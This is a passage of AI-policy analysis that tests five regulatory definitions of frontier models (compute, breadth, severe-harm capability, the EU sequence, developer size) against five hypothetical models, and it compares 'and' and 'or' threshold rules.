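The differences are easiest to see with particular models. These five are hypothetical, but their figures resemble those of real ones.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Abilities | Developer |
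|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 5 × 10^26 | Broad; can take over a small company's network | Spends billions of dollars a year on AI |
| Year-old flagship | 2 × 10^26 | Broad; gets partway through such an attack | The same company |
| Small distilled model | 3 × 10^24 | Broad; gets partway through such an attack | A start-up |
| DNA model | 2 × 10^24 | Narrow; could help an expert design a dangerous virus | A research institute |
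| Cyber fine-tune | 5 × 10^25, nearly all from the original model | Broad; can take over a small company's network | A start-up using another company's open-weight model |

The five definitions are a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, competence at a wide range of tasks, an ability that could lead to severe harm, the EU's sequence for systemic risk, and development by a developer that spends at least $1 billion a year on AI. A model meets the severe-harm definition if it can take over the network by itself or materially help an expert design a dangerous virus.

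| Model | Compute | Breadth | Severe harm | EU sequence | Developer size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Year-old flagship | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless rebutted | Yes |
| Small distilled model | No | Yes | No | Only if designated | No |
| DNA model | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cyber fine-tune | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |

Every definition covers the flagship. Only the severe-harm definition exempts the year-old flagship, because that model cannot complete the attack. With better tools, it might complete the attack and lose the exemption.

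If the large company had distilled the smaller model from its own flagship, the size definition would cover the distilled model, while the other four answers would stay the same. Counting the compute used to generate the synthetic training data would not bring the model above the EU's compute threshold. If a model with 400 billion parameters generated 100 billion training tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, that would take 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^11, or 8 × 10^22 FLOP. The total would still be only about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

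Only the severe-harm definition covers the DNA model. The EU excludes it at the first step because it lacks breadth, so its biological outputs never count. The cyber fine-tune probably qualifies in the EU because its total compute includes the compute used for the original model. It would be strange, though, for the original developer to carry all the duties if the start-up's own training made the model dangerous.

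An "and" rule that required both 10^26 FLOP and a severe-harm ability would cover only the flagship. An "or" rule would cover everything except the distilled model, so it would catch all three dangerous models with one false alarm. This is the best result in the example, but it assumes that somebody tested the DNA model and the fine-tune, and their compute counts would not have prompted those tests. A law could prompt them with easily checked signs of danger, such as training data that consists mostly of biological sequences or a developer that advertises its model for hacking, though the second sign would be easy to hide.
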